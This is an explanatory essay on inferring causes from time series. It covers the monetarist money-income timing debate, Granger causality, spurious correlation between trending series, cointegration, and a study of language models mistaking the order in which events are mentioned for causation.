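Economists who study a whole country can't compare it with a second copy, the way vaccine researchers compare people who got a vaccine with people who did not. In the 1960s, economists disagreed about whether changes in the amount of money cause booms and recessions, and part of the evidence was that money changed first.

Milton Friedman and other monetarists held that changes in the money supply (cash and bank deposits) explain much of the rise and fall of national income. Followers of John Maynard Keynes thought spending, especially business investment, was the most important factor. Policy depended on which view was right. In the slides for a Nobel lecture, the economist Christopher Sims recalls an equation that predicted income from current and past money growth and implied that constant money growth would eliminate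 most of the business cycle (Sims, 2018).

### How far ahead money moved

In *Money and Business Cycles* (1965, first published in 1963), Friedman and Schwartz compared American money and business activity back to the 1860s. The amount of money usually rises even in a recession, so they measured its growth rate. Over 21 business cycles between 1870 and 1960, money growth peaked on average 18 months before business activity did, and reached its low point 12 months before. When they dated the turns by sudden steps in money growth, the average leads shrank to 7 and 4 months. The leads varied a lot from cycle to cycle, with standard deviations of about six to eight months.

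Part of this lead comes from comparing the growth of money with the level of income. Anything that rises and falls smoothly grows fastest a quarter of a cycle before its peak. If a business cycle lasts 48 months and money rises and falls in step with income, money growth will peak 12 months before income. Even if money lags income by three months, its growth will still peak nine months before income.

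It is also unclear which turning points belong together. In a 48-month cycle, a peak in money growth that comes 18 months before the business peak also comes six months after the previous business low. Someone could therefore argue that recessions speed up money growth. Friedman and Schwartz considered a reading of this kind but concluded that their tests favoured money's long lead over business.

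They did not think the lead proved their case, and wrote that the evidence up to that point was "much less decisive about the direction of influence". They imagined discovering that the production of dressmakers' pins had risen and fallen ahead of business for ninety years. Nobody would conclude that pins cause recessions, because pins are a tiny part of the economy and nobody can think of a way for them to affect the rest of it. Money is used throughout the economy, and economists can think of several ways for it to affect business. The money theory therefore has a higher prior than the pin theory, in the sense used earlier for the cellar pump.

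### Tobin's two imaginary economies

James Tobin, a Keynesian at Yale, replied in May 1970 with "Money and Income: Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc?" According to Hammond (1996), in *Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc*, the paper overshadowed a similar exchange between Friedman and the economist John Culbertson ten years earlier. Tobin built one model economy in which money has no effect on income and another in which money drives the business cycle, then compared the timing in each.

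HET Website's *The Money-Income Causality Debate* explains how money can lead income in the first economy without affecting it:

1. Something other than money, such as business investment, makes income rise and fall.
2. The central bank supplies as much money as people want to hold.
3. People want more money when their income is higher, and also when they are wealthier. Their wealth includes the government debt they own.
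4. As income rises, the government collects more tax, borrows less and may repay some of its debt. The public's holdings of debt then grow more slowly or shrink, which holds back the demand for money.
5. Money growth therefore slows while income is still rising.

A simplified version shows how long the lead can be. If people want to hold an amount of money equal to a × income + b × government debt, then

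money growth = a × income growth + b × government deficit,

because the deficit is what the government adds to its debt. Suppose that income follows a smooth 48-month cycle and that the two terms on the right vary equally widely. Measured from their averages, with the largest swing of each term set to 1, they behave like this:

| Months after income's low point | Income | Income growth term | Deficit term | Money growth |
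|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 6 | −0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +1.4 |
| 12 | 0 | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 18 | +0.7 | +0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 24 | +1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 30 | +0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| 36 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 42 | −0.7 | −0.7 | +0.7 | 0 |

Money growth peaks in month 6 and income in month 24, a lead of 18 months. This equals the average lead Friedman and Schwartz found at peaks, even though money has no effect in this economy. The exact match depends on giving the two terms equal weight, but any mixture of them produces a lead between 12 and 24 months.

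In Tobin's second economy, the demand for money depends on permanent income, the income people regard as normal for them. Friedman had used this idea to explain why income rises and falls more than money does. Permanent income changes slowly, so when the central bank creates more money, current income has to rise a lot before people want to hold all the new money. If permanent income moves towards current income at a rate of 40 per cent of the gap per year, and people hold money in proportion to permanent income, money growth leads income by only about two months in a 48-month cycle.

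So the long lead that looked like evidence for Friedman's theory fits a model in which money has no effect on income better than one in which money drives income. Tobin told a conference on Nantucket in 1969 that the first model matched Friedman and Schwartz's summary of the timing precisely, while the second diverged from it considerably. He concluded that timing is "no evidence about causation whatsoever". That goes too far, since his own exercise used timing as evidence against one version of Friedman's theory. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable the observed lead is under each theory, and a long lead is quite probable if money only responds to income.

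### Friedman's reply and Tobin's retort

Friedman denied having claimed that changes in money are the principal cause of changes in income. Hoover (2004), in *Milton Friedman's Stance*, reports that in his published reply Friedman also criticised Tobin for talking loosely about causes, and accepted that money and income influence each other. In a letter that Hammond quotes, Friedman called cause "a very tricky concept" and said he tried to avoid the word in technical writing. Hoover counted only nine uses of "cause" or "causal" in the 814 pages of Friedman and Schwartz's *A Monetary History of the United States*. But the book is full of substitutes such as "produced", "influenced" and "was a consequence of", so Hoover concludes that Friedman was still making causal claims.

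At the 1969 conference, Tobin replied that if Friedman knew timing had nothing to do with causation, then the many pages about timing were "descriptive but irrelevant detail", although an unwary reader might think they were there to make a point about causes. Friedman and Schwartz had warned such readers with their pins. But Tobin was right that the leads were weak evidence of causation, and his criticism was useful to anyone who had forgotten that warning.

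Tobin also made an argument that did not depend on timing. Even if shoe sales and national income had risen and fallen together for years, nobody would expect to control income by making shoe production grow at a steady 4 per cent, because shoemakers respond to demand. Monetarists complained that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had likewise let the money supply rise whenever business expanded. If they were right, Tobin said, the past association between money and income largely reflects how the Federal Reserve responded, and monetarists cannot also use it to show that money controls income.

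In *The causal direction between money and prices*, Hoover observes that both men seem to have thought of causality in terms of what someone can control rather than what comes first. In Pearl's notation, they wanted to know P(income | do(money)).

### Granger's two regressions

Meanwhile, in 1969, the economist Clive Granger had proposed a more demanding way to use the order of events. His method uses every observation, whereas comparing turning points uses only a few dates from each cycle. A series X "Granger-causes" a series Y if past values of X and Y together predict Y better than past values of Y alone.

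The usual test fits two regressions. The first predicts Y from its own past, and the second adds the past of X:

Y(t) = c + a₁Y(t−1) + … + a_pY(t−p) + error

Y(t) = c + a₁Y(t−1) + … + a_pY(t−p) + b₁X(t−1) + … + b_pX(t−p) + error

Here p is the number of past periods, or lags, that the researcher includes, and the regression estimates the coefficients afresh each time. If X adds nothing, all the b coefficients are zero. An F-test checks whether the second regression predicts better than chance would explain:

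F = [(S₁ − S₂)/p] ÷ [S₂/(n − 2p − 1)],

where S₁ and S₂ are the sums of the squared errors in the two regressions and n is the number of observations.

Suppose a researcher has 80 quarters of data and uses four lags. Predicting income from its own past leaves a sum of squared errors of 100, and adding past money reduces it to 85. Then F is (15/4) ÷ (85/71), or about 3.1. If past money were useless, F would exceed 2.5 only about one time in twenty, so the researcher concludes that money Granger-causes income. With only 20 quarters, the same 15 per cent reduction gives an F of 0.5, which chance could easily produce. The researcher then swaps the two series to test whether past income helps predict money.

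*The Relationship Between Financial Indicators and Economic Activity* points out that passing this test is harder for money than moving first, because past money must add information that past income does not contain. Money would fail the test in the simplified version of Tobin's first economy. Money growth there depends only on income, so a researcher who knows enough of income's past learns nothing more from past money, however long its lead.

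### What Sims found

In 1972 Sims applied Granger's idea to postwar American money and income. He used a different form of the test, which Estima's software manual *Testing Causality* presents alongside the usual one. This form uses past, present and future values of one series, here money, to explain the other, income. If income influences later money, future money will be correlated with today's income and will seem to help explain it. If future money adds nothing, there is no sign that income influences money.

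Sims found that money Granger-caused income but not the reverse. This supported the monetarists and counted against the view that the central bank had merely supplied money in response to income. In his 1972 paper, quoted in Mises Wire's *Granger Causality*, Sims acknowledged that the method rests on "a sophisticated version" of the post hoc principle.

The result did not hold when Sims added other variables. In 1980 he used vector autoregression, which predicts each of several series from the past of all of them. HET Website reports that when he included interest rates and prices, cycles before the Second World War still seemed to support the monetarists, but after the war interest rates accounted for most of the effect on output that economists had attributed to money. In a system of six variables, Sims (1980) also rejected a restriction under which shocks to monetary policy could explain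 nearly all of the cyclical variation in the real economy.

HET Website concludes that this defeated the monetarists' hopes, but the result has more than one explanation. Interest rates may respond early to news about the economy, in which case neither they nor money need be the cause. But central banks also act on the economy through interest rates. If an interest rate is a step between policy and output, including it in the forecast can remove money's predictive power even though monetary policy matters a great deal.

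The answer also depends on how researchers prepare the data. Stock and Watson, in *Interpreting the Evidence on Money-Income Causality*, found that growth in M1, a narrow measure of money, did not Granger-cause growth in industrial production. When they measured how far money growth was from a straight-line trend, it did, even with prices and interest rates in the regression. (Series with trends cause wider problems, which the next section takes up.)

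### People who act on what they expect

Christmas cards arrive before Christmas but don't cause it. The money supply also surges in December, and Nicholas Kaldor, a Keynesian critic of Friedman, is supposed to have announced that he had therefore found the cause of Christmas. Granger's test would not identify either cards or money as a cause of Christmas. Christmas comes every twelve months, so its own past predicts it perfectly and neither series can improve the prediction.

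Events that do not follow a calendar are harder. Suppose a company's dividend each quarter is equally likely to be high or low, whatever past dividends were. Investors see the company's order book a quarter ahead and bid the share price up or down accordingly. Past dividends then do not help predict the next one, but the share price predicts it every time. The price Granger-causes the dividend, but the orders determine both, so a speculator who pushed the price up would not make the company pay more.

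Money may lead income for the same reason. According to Econlib's *Biography of Christopher Sims*, the Keynesian argument is that people hold more money when they expect their income to rise. Businesses may also borrow to build up stocks of goods before sales increase, and bank lending creates deposits, which count as money. Hines (1983), in *The Business Cycle and Money, An Analysis of the Inventory Investment Hypothesis*, found that borrowing for stocks could account for the observed timing only in combination with other mechanisms, such as households adjusting what they hold their savings in.

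### One cause with two delays

A hidden common cause can produce the same pattern without anybody expecting anything. Suppose that rain in the hills, Z, raises one stream after an hour and a different stream after two hours. The readings at the two gauges are

X(t) = Z(t−1) + noise

Y(t) = Z(t−2) + noise.

Neither stream flows into the other, and a researcher has the two gauges but no record of the rain. To predict the second stream at time t, the researcher would need to know Z(t−2). The first gauge registered it an hour ago, since

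X(t−1) = Z(t−2) + noise.

Suppose each hour's rainfall is independent of the hour before, with a variance of 1, and each gauge's noise is independent with a variance of 0.25, so Y has a variance of 1.25. Y's own past doesn't help predict it, because it reflects only earlier rain. The best prediction from X multiplies its last reading by 1/1.25, or 0.8, and leaves a variance of 1.25 − 0.8 = 0.45. Adding X therefore reduces the variance of the prediction error by 64 per cent. With 100 observations and one lag of each series, F would be about 170.

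The test finds no effect of Y on X, because the past of Y contains only rain from hour t−3 or earlier, which has no bearing on X(t). The researcher therefore gets the same result as Sims did for money and income, a clear effect one way and none the other, even though emptying a tank of water into the first stream would do nothing to the second.

More observations would only raise F. A record of the rain would solve the problem, because Z(t−2) screens off X(t−1) from Y(t). Once the regression includes Z(t−2), the coefficient on X falls to zero. Economists attempted the same kind of check when they added interest rates to the regressions for money and income.

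### A policy that hides its own effect

Granger's test can also miss a real and powerful cause. Suppose that money affects income one for one in the following period, and that income also suffers shocks that the central bank can see coming:

income(t) = money(t−1) + shock(t−1) + noise(t).

All quantities are deviations from normal. If the central bank always sets money equal to minus the shock, their effects on income cancel and income varies only with the noise. With a variance of 3 for the shocks and 1 for the noise, the policy cuts the variance of income from 4 to 1. But the correlation between past money and income is zero, so a researcher would find that money does not Granger-cause income. Good records of the shocks would not help, because no regression can separate the effect of money from the effect of the shocks when one is always exactly minus the other.

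The answer is even worse if the central bank offsets only half of each shock. Money is then −½ × shock, and income is +½ × shock plus noise. On average, income falls by one unit for every unit by which money rises, so the researcher would conclude that creating money causes recessions, although each unit of money actually raises income by one unit.

Buiter (1984), in *Granger-Causality and Stabilization Policy*, extends Tobin's argument to economies in which people form expectations rationally. Buiter gives examples in which the central bank's rule changes how much output varies even though money does not Granger-cause output, and describes Granger-causality tests as measures of "incremental predictive content", which cannot show what would happen under a different policy.

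### Recording too seldom or looking back too briefly

The result of a Granger test also depends on how many past time steps it includes. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing*, simulated a signal x that influenced a second signal y after about 50 time steps. The influence made up 80 per cent of y and noise the other 20. Granger tests that included fewer than 50 past steps could not reliably detect the link, because the cause lay outside the window.

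Butler and colleagues then kept the window at five lags and threw away observations. Keeping one observation in ten turned the 50-step delay into five lags, which just fitted into the window, and keeping one in 50 turned it into a single lag. The test worked best roughly between these limits. With even fewer observations, cause and effect would fall into the same interval, and the data would no longer show which came first. Newer machine-learning methods were also sensitive to the window length and the share of observations kept.

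Choosing a suitable number of past steps for the model requires some idea of how long the cause takes to act, which is often what the researcher wants to find out. Butler and colleagues describe an earlier study of two brain regions in which experts expected a delay of about 8 milliseconds. With one measurement every millisecond, the estimated influence was strongest when the model went back about eight steps, and weaker when it went back much less or much further.

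A very long window doesn't help a learner with little data. Fifty lags of two series require 101 coefficients, but twenty years of quarterly figures supply only 80 observations. Early economic data can also be too infrequent to show a short lead. Friedman and Schwartz had only annual or half-yearly figures for money before 1907, so they could not have seen a two-month lead in those years.

### What the test is good for

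These examples are consistent with Granger's test correctly measuring whether one series improves the prediction of another. That is what a forecaster wants to know, and the upstream gauge does help to predict the other stream. The test can also provide evidence against a theory. According to Estima's manual, some theories imply that one series does not Granger-cause another, so finding Granger causality counts against them. For example, Sims's 1972 result counts against the view that money contains no information about future income beyond what income's own past contains.

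Concluding that one series causes the other requires further assumptions. *Causal Ordering for Structure Learning from Time Series* (Sanchez, Machlanski et al., 2025) lists the standard ones for methods that look for causes in time series: causes come before their effects or at the same time step, the data include every common cause, and the causal relationships stay the same throughout. The researcher must also record the data often enough and look back far enough. Even then, these methods will miss a cause if the central bank perfectly offsets its effects.

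These assumptions are more believable for some systems than for others. *SEQ2CAUSE* (Math, 2026) uses a neural network trained to predict the next event in a sequence, and tests whether each earlier event improves the network's predictions. The data include fault logs from vehicles, with about 29,000 types of event. The method also assumes there are no hidden common causes. A car's sensors may record most of what matters inside the car, but no set of economic statistics includes everything that businesses know about next year's orders.

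### Changes in money that came from outside

Better evidence would come from changes in money that were unrelated to where the economy was heading. Even a central bank that offset every shock could reveal money's effect by tossing a coin each quarter to decide whether to add or remove a little extra money. No central bank does this. Tobin said in 1969 that monetarists might one day persuade the Federal Reserve to provide a controlled experiment.

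Friedman and Schwartz looked for natural substitutes for experiments, and thought these much more convincing than their timing figures. From 1896 to 1913 the American money supply grew mainly because miners around the world found new gold and better ways to extract it. The expansion of American business could not explain this growth, because by itself it would have sent gold out of the country and reduced the money supply. In January and June 1920 the Federal Reserve sharply raised the rate at which it lent to banks, and in 1936 and 1937 it doubled the reserves that banks had to hold. After each of these episodes, the money supply fell and there was a severe recession.

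They also pointed out that money and business had kept much the same relationship under a gold standard, a paper currency and the Federal Reserve. If business had determined money, a change in the system that supplied money should have changed the relationship. They admitted that this was not decisive, because about half of the cyclical variation in money growth came from shifts between cash and bank deposits, which people made in much the same way under every system.

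The changes in money in the historical episodes were not random either. The Federal Reserve raised its rates in 1920 during an inflationary boom, which might have ended in a slump anyway. Bank runs account for much of the fall in money in four of the six deep depressions that Friedman and Schwartz discuss, and people are more likely to run on banks when business is already bad. The largest fall in the money supply, 35 per cent between 1929 and 1933, is also the most disputed case. Peter Temin argued in 1976 that a shortage of money should have raised interest rates, but they fell substantially. According to the HET Website, that prediction follows only from a strict version of monetarism.

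Later economists have kept looking for central bank decisions that they can treat as outside events. Hoover and Perez (1994), in *Post hoc ergo propter once more*, re-evaluated one such study, "Does monetary policy matter?", in what they called the spirit of James Tobin. A date when the central bank decided to tighten policy is useful only if the economy was not about to turn down for the same reason. If a jump in oil prices leads the central bank to raise interest rates and factories to cut production, the decision will come before the recession whether or not it contributed to the recession.

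## Church marriages and mortality: series that drift together

Two series can move together for decades without being connected. Udny Yule's *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926) gives an example. Between 1866 and 1911, the Church of England's share of all marriages and the death rate both fell, with a correlation of 0.95.

Hardly anyone would conclude that church weddings caused deaths, yet the correlation is overwhelming evidence of a link by the usual test. If the series were unrelated, the correlation would have a standard error of 1/√46, or 0.147. The observed correlation is more than six times as large, and Yule put the odds against such a coincidence at many millions to one.

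Yule thought the correlation was a fluke that would disappear in a much longer record. He imagined an enthusiast attributing it to a common cause, arguing that the progress of science had both drawn couples away from the Church and helped people live longer. But with some ingenuity, Yule wrote, it is possible "to rationalize very nearly anything". If the correlation was a fluke, the usual test was very badly wrong.

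### Why 46 years are not 46 observations

The test assumes that each year is independent of the year before. But the Church's share of marriages changed little from one year to the next. The death rate fluctuated more, but it was below its average in only one of the first 23 years and above it in only five of the last 23. The 46 years therefore amount to a single coincidence, that both series fell.

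The effective number of observations measures how much independent information a record contains. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, quote a formula by the statistician Maurice Kendall for the variance of a correlation between two unrelated series. It implies that

effective number = n × (1 − ab) / (1 + ab),

where n is the number of years, a is the correlation between one year's value and the next in the first series, and b is the same for the second. For 46 years, with a and b equal, the formula gives these results:

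| Correlation between neighbouring years | Effective observations | Standard error | Size of 0.95 in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 0.15 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 0.19 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.31 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.46 | 2.1 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.65 | 1.5 |

If neighbouring years have a correlation of 0.9, the 46 years are worth about five independent observations, and a correlation of 0.95 is no longer astonishing. (The formula assumes that each series keeps returning to a fixed average, and it becomes rough when a and b are close to 1.)

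Recording the same period more often does not help. Monthly figures would give 552 observations, but neighbouring months would have a correlation of about 0.99, so the effective number would still be about five. The problem arises only when both series are persistent. If either a or b is zero, the formula gives an effective number of n, and the usual test works.

Yule checked the reasoning by drawing numbered cards and counters at random. He used the draws to make three kinds of series, all unrelated to one another, and calculated 600 correlations for each kind, using ten observations at a time.

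| How Yule made the series | Correlations stronger than 0.8, positive or negative |
|---|---|
| Independent random numbers | 4 of 600 (0.7%) |
| Running totals of random numbers | 71 of 600 (12%) |
| Smoother series, which tend to keep rising or keep falling | 349 of 600 (58%) |

The true correlation was zero in every case. For the smooth series, the measured correlations were most often close to +1 or −1, because over a short period each series usually either rises or falls throughout. Two such series look strongly related, positively if they move in the same direction and negatively if they move in opposite directions.

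### Why more data can make the problem worse

Each of Yule's running totals is a random walk, a series in which each value is the previous value plus an independent random step. Granger and Newbold thought that many economic series behave almost like this. They simulated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 steps long, and used a standard regression to test whether one walk in each pair explained the other. At the 5 per cent level, the test should have found a relationship in about five pairs, but it found one in 76. When they used five unrelated walks to explain a sixth, the figure rose to 96.

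A larger sample normally corrects chance correlations, but not those between drifting series. Phillips proved in *Understanding Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (1986) that for two independent random walks, the test statistic grows without limit as the sample grows.

With independent observations, chance correlations shrink towards zero as data accumulate, and so does the threshold for significance. Random walks have no fixed average to return to. A walk four times as long typically strays about twice as far, so a long walk looks like an enlarged short one, with a few big swings. The correlation between two unrelated walks therefore has a typical size of about 0.5, whether they have 50 steps or 5,000. But the significance threshold falls from 0.28 with 50 observations to 0.09 with 500 and 0.03 with 5,000, so more of these chance correlations count as significant as the walks get longer.

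Series that do return to an average are less misleading, since the correlation between unrelated ones shrinks to zero as the series get longer. But if neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9 in both series, the usual test still understates the standard error by a factor of about three, so it wrongly indicates a relationship in about 53 per cent of unrelated pairs in large samples of any size. Granger, Hyung and Jeon, in *Spurious regressions with stationary series*, also found that these false relationships appear regardless of sample size.

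Phillips later defended such regressions in part, arguing in *Spurious Regression Unmasked* that a regression can validly represent a trending series even when the explanatory series is independent of it. The church marriage figures may well describe the fall in mortality accurately for those years, but that gives no reason to expect that more church weddings would have led to more deaths.

### Either series can come first

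Yule's calculations show why checking which series moved first rarely settles the matter. He calculated the correlation between a series and its own values some years later. For an index of European wheat prices from 1545 to 1844, the correlation was 0.92 after one year, 0.75 after ten and still 0.53 after forty. For a smooth cycle lasting 360 years, it was 0.985 after ten years.

If a series is almost the same as it was a few years earlier, shifting it by a few years hardly changes its correlation with anything else. For example, if the 360-year cycle has a correlation of 0.95 with another series, the correlation must still be between 0.88 and 0.99 after a shift of ten years in either direction.

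The philosopher Elliott Sober made up a small data set that shows the same thing. *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* (2001) uses it for a different argument, discussed below.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level in Venice | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Price of bread in Britain | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

The two series have a correlation of 0.99. The correlation is 0.98 between each year's sea level and the previous year's bread price, and 0.97 between each year's bread price and the previous year's sea level. Someone could therefore claim that bread prices lead sea level, or the reverse. Both claims are consistent with the temporal priority principle, and the correlations give almost no reason to prefer either.

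Searching for the best lag adds another source of error. A researcher who tries every whole-year shift from ten years back to ten years forward calculates 21 correlations. If the series were unrelated and had no drift, 21 independent tests would produce at least one correlation significant at the 5 per cent level 66 per cent of the time. With drifting series, the 21 correlations resemble one another, so each extra shift adds less risk, but any one of them is likely to look significant. The largest correlation will usually occur at a shift other than zero, so the researcher can report that one series "leads" the other by, say, four years. If the series are unrelated, either one is equally likely to appear to lead.

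Granger's test accounts for each series' own past, which partly solves this problem, but its usual significance cut-offs can also be wrong for drifting series.

### Bread, the sea and the common cause principle

Sober used the figures to attack Reichenbach's common cause principle, that if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. If the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain rise for separate reasons, Sober argued, they are correlated without any causal connection, and the principle is false.

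Yule expected his nonsense correlation to vanish in a longer record, because he had in mind series that eventually reverse direction. But Sober's two series could keep rising, in which case a longer record would show the same correlation.

The economist Kevin Hoover replied that the two series are not correlated in the required sense. San Pedro, in a reassessment also called *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, explains that Hoover distinguishes an association in a sample from a correlation, which is a property of the probabilities behind the sample. If history ran many times and the sea level and the price of bread were independent, bread would be no more expensive than normal for year 8 in the histories where the sea was unusually high for year 8. The eight pairs of figures come from a single history, and comparing them with their eight-year averages does not test this.

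The philosopher Daniel Steel considered the correlation genuine and attributed it to mixing different periods. Suppose that in an early period the sea level is high in 10 per cent of years and bread is expensive in 10 per cent, independently, and that in a late period both figures are 90 per cent. If we pool equal numbers of early and late years, each occurs half the time, but they occur together in 41 per cent of years rather than the 25 per cent expected if they were independent. This is because years with a high sea level are more likely to be late years, when bread is usually expensive too. Steel concluded that Sober did have a counterexample, but held that the principle cannot be applied to series of this kind.

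San Pedro points out that the year screens off sea level from the price of bread. Both are above average in all of Sober's last four years, and neither is in any of the first four. A mathematical theorem guarantees that one can always extend a probability model to include something that screens off a given correlation. But something that screens off a correlation need not cause it. San Pedro finds it hard to see how a date could be a cause, and Yule also refused to treat time as a causal factor. Nobody can change the year to test its effect on the price of bread. San Pedro therefore suggests that the correlation is purely formal and may not need a causal explanation.

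The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that proposed counterexamples to the principle typically raise questions about its scope without refuting it outright. Much of this dispute is about what should count as a correlation. In practice, both sides would give a learner much the same advice, which is not to look for a common cause just because two series have both risen.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

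The simplest remedy is differencing, which replaces each value with its change since the previous one. The differences of a random walk are independent steps, so the usual test works again. In Granger and Newbold's simulations, differencing cut the share of unrelated pairs that looked related from 76 per cent to 8 per cent.

The correlation in Sober's figures falls from 0.99 to 0.47 when yearly changes are compared instead of levels. The remaining correlation depends entirely on year 5, when the sea level rose by 3 and the price of bread by 4, because the sea level rose by 1 in every other year. With seven changes, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong more than a quarter of the time.

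The effect can be just as large in real data. Granger and Newbold describe a 1971 study that used the money supply and autonomous expenditure (spending that does not depend on current income) to explain British consumption from 1947 to 1962. The regression on levels explained 99 per cent of the variation, but the one on yearly changes explained none.

Differencing can also make the order of events informative again. In Yule's wheat price series, the correlation between one year's price and the next was 0.92, but the correlation between one year's change and the next was only 0.07. Shifting one series of changes by a year therefore pairs the other with quite different numbers. If one series responds to the other a year later, the delay may then show up.

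But differencing discards information about the long run. Suppose two gauges measure the level of the same lake. The level follows a random walk with daily steps of variance 1, and each reading has an independent error, also of variance 1. Over 50 days, the two sets of readings would have a correlation of about 0.9. Each daily change in a gauge's readings contains one real step and two errors, so the two gauges' changes have a correlation of only 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33. With 20 days of readings, someone who looked only at changes could easily conclude that the gauges were unrelated.

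Errors like these also make the test on changes less reliable. When Granger and Newbold added independent noise to their random walks, it gave false positives about twice as often as it should have. They recommended building models both with levels and with changes, then interpreting the results together.

### Testing for a shared long-run path

The lake gauges suggest another way to distinguish a real connection from accidental drift. Each gauge's readings wander, but the gap between them does not. Engle and Granger (1987), in *Co-integration and Error Correction*, developed methods for series like these, which economists call cointegrated. Two wandering series x and y are cointegrated if there is some number β for which

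gap = y − βx

keeps returning to a stable average. As the lecture notes *Cointegration and Error Correction Models* explain, a regression on levels can then be meaningful. For two unrelated random walks, no value of β stops the gap from wandering.

To test for cointegration, a researcher can estimate β by regression and then check whether the gap tends to close. The check needs a stricter cut-off than usual, because the regression has already chosen the β that makes the gap look small. If the gap does tend to close, the researcher can estimate an error correction model:

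change in y = −α × (previous gap) + effects of recent changes + noise.

If α is 0.2 and y is 10 units above the level implied by its normal relationship with x, this term lowers y by 2 units in the next period. A similar equation for x shows whether x also adjusts. If only y adjusts, then y follows x in a stronger sense than a shared decline can show.

Even so, cointegration does not establish that x causes y. The water level determines the readings of both lake gauges, and neither gauge affects the other. If one gauge responded a day late, its readings would do most of the adjusting and would seem to follow the other's.

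The method also needs a long record. A gap that closes by 10 per cent a year takes nearly seven years to halve, so 46 years contain only about seven such periods. With so few, a gap that closes slowly is hard to tell from one that wanders. Because the years contain so little independent information, this test may miss a real connection and the usual test finds false ones.

### False links in current programs

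Programs that search for causes among many series face this problem with every pair. Ferdous, Stockwell and Gani (2026), in *DCD*, tested several of these programs on simulated data with trends, seasonal cycles and known short-term causes, including PCMCI+, which uses conditional independence tests like the PC algorithm, and DYNOTEARS, which scores whole graphs.

| Observations | PCMCI+: links that were false | PCMCI+: true links found | DYNOTEARS: links that were false | DYNOTEARS: true links found |
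|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 79% | 27% | 90% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 28% | 90% | 50% |
| 1,500 | 82% | 25% | 91% | 49% |

Tripling the amount of data did not reduce the share of false links. Ferdous and colleagues conclude that PCMCI+ suffers from bias rather than a shortage of data, because shared trends look like dependence and a larger sample makes them easier to detect. The order of events does not prevent these errors either, since a false link between two trending series can point forward in time.

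Removing the trends and seasonal cycles before the analysis helped, but not enough. In a test with six variables and 1,000 observations, this cut PCMCI+'s share of false links from 81 to 59 per cent and raised the share of true links found from 45 to 83 per cent. For DYNOTEARS, the share of false links fell from 85 to 68 per cent.

Ferdous and colleagues' own program, DCD, analyses trends, seasonal cycles and the remaining short-term movements separately. It found 79 per cent of the true links at every sample size, but 36 to 40 per cent of the links it drew were false. It can also draw an arrow from time to a variable, which records a trend in that variable without attributing the trend to another variable.

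The simulated trends were steep. A variable could rise by up to 200 units over 1,000 observations, while its random noise was typically well below 1 unit. The programs would probably draw fewer false links on data that drift more gently. The researchers also ran the rival programs mostly on default settings and did not test them on differenced data.

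## Language models that read "before" as "because"

Unlike economic figures and health records, a text can mention events in a different order from the one in which they happened. In "the street is wet because it rained", the rain happened first but is mentioned second. A learner that has only text can mistake the order of mention for the order of occurrence. Even if it gets the order of occurrence right, it can still commit the post hoc fallacy of assuming that the earlier event caused the later one.

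Language models, which learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, can make both mistakes. This is hard to test because a model that answers "smoking causes cancer" may only be repeating its training text. Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, avoided this problem by inventing events that no text had described.

### A hundred invented events

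Joshi and colleagues named 100 events "event1", "event2" and so on, and linked them in a hidden causal graph. They generated short scenarios that never stated which event caused which. Some datasets described only the timing of events, with sentences such as "event7 preceded event28", and causes always came before their effects. Another dataset described only whether events happened in the same place. Another contained only counterfactuals, which describe what would have happened if an event had not occurred.

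Each dataset had 40,000 scenarios. The researchers used 36,000 of them to fine-tune Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023, and kept the rest to check the training. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new text. Most of the tests used the smallest version, which has 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

For each pair of events, the researchers compared the probabilities the fine-tuned model gave to sentences meaning "X causes Y", "Y causes X" and "neither causes the other", and counted the most probable sentence as its answer. Random guessing would pick "X causes Y" a third of the time.

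### When the order of mention takes over

In one dataset the earlier event always came first in the sentence, as in "X preceded Y". In another it always came second, as in "Y followed X". Both wordings give the same information about time. The table shows how often the model concluded that X caused Y, for pairs in which it really did:

| Wording in training | Tested with "X causes Y" | Tested with "Y is caused by X" |
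|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.6% | 1.9% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

The model inferred the causal link only when the test sentence named the events in the same order as the training sentences. After training on "X preceded Y", it usually preferred "X is caused by Y" to "Y is caused by X", which violates the temporal priority principle that causes come before their effects.

These pairs had a real causal link, but the researchers found the same error in unrelated pairs after training the model on sentences about location, again with a fixed order of mention. When the test wording matched that order, the model chose a causal link in 90.5 per cent of cases and correctly rejected the link in only 3 per cent.

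Larger versions of Llama 2, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, also relied on the order in which events were mentioned. Varying the wording of the training sentences reduced this reliance more than enlarging the model did. Even when only one training sentence in ten named the events in the opposite order, the model relied on the order of mention much less.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that models learn this habit because writers tend to mention causes first. They took 40 familiar causal relations, such as smoking and cancer, and searched the Pile, a large public collection of text, for places where cause and effect appeared close together. The cause came first 60.8 per cent of the time. (Meta has not released Llama 2's own training text.)

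If a reader knows that one of two things causes the other, a single mention of them in a given order favours the first-named as the cause by about 1.5 to 1. Ten independent mentions in the same order would favour it by about 80 to 1. But the mentions in the experiment were not independent, because the researchers had fixed the wording. Repeating them added no evidence, just as repeated runs add none when a computer screen that is always slow shows the same wrong order each time.

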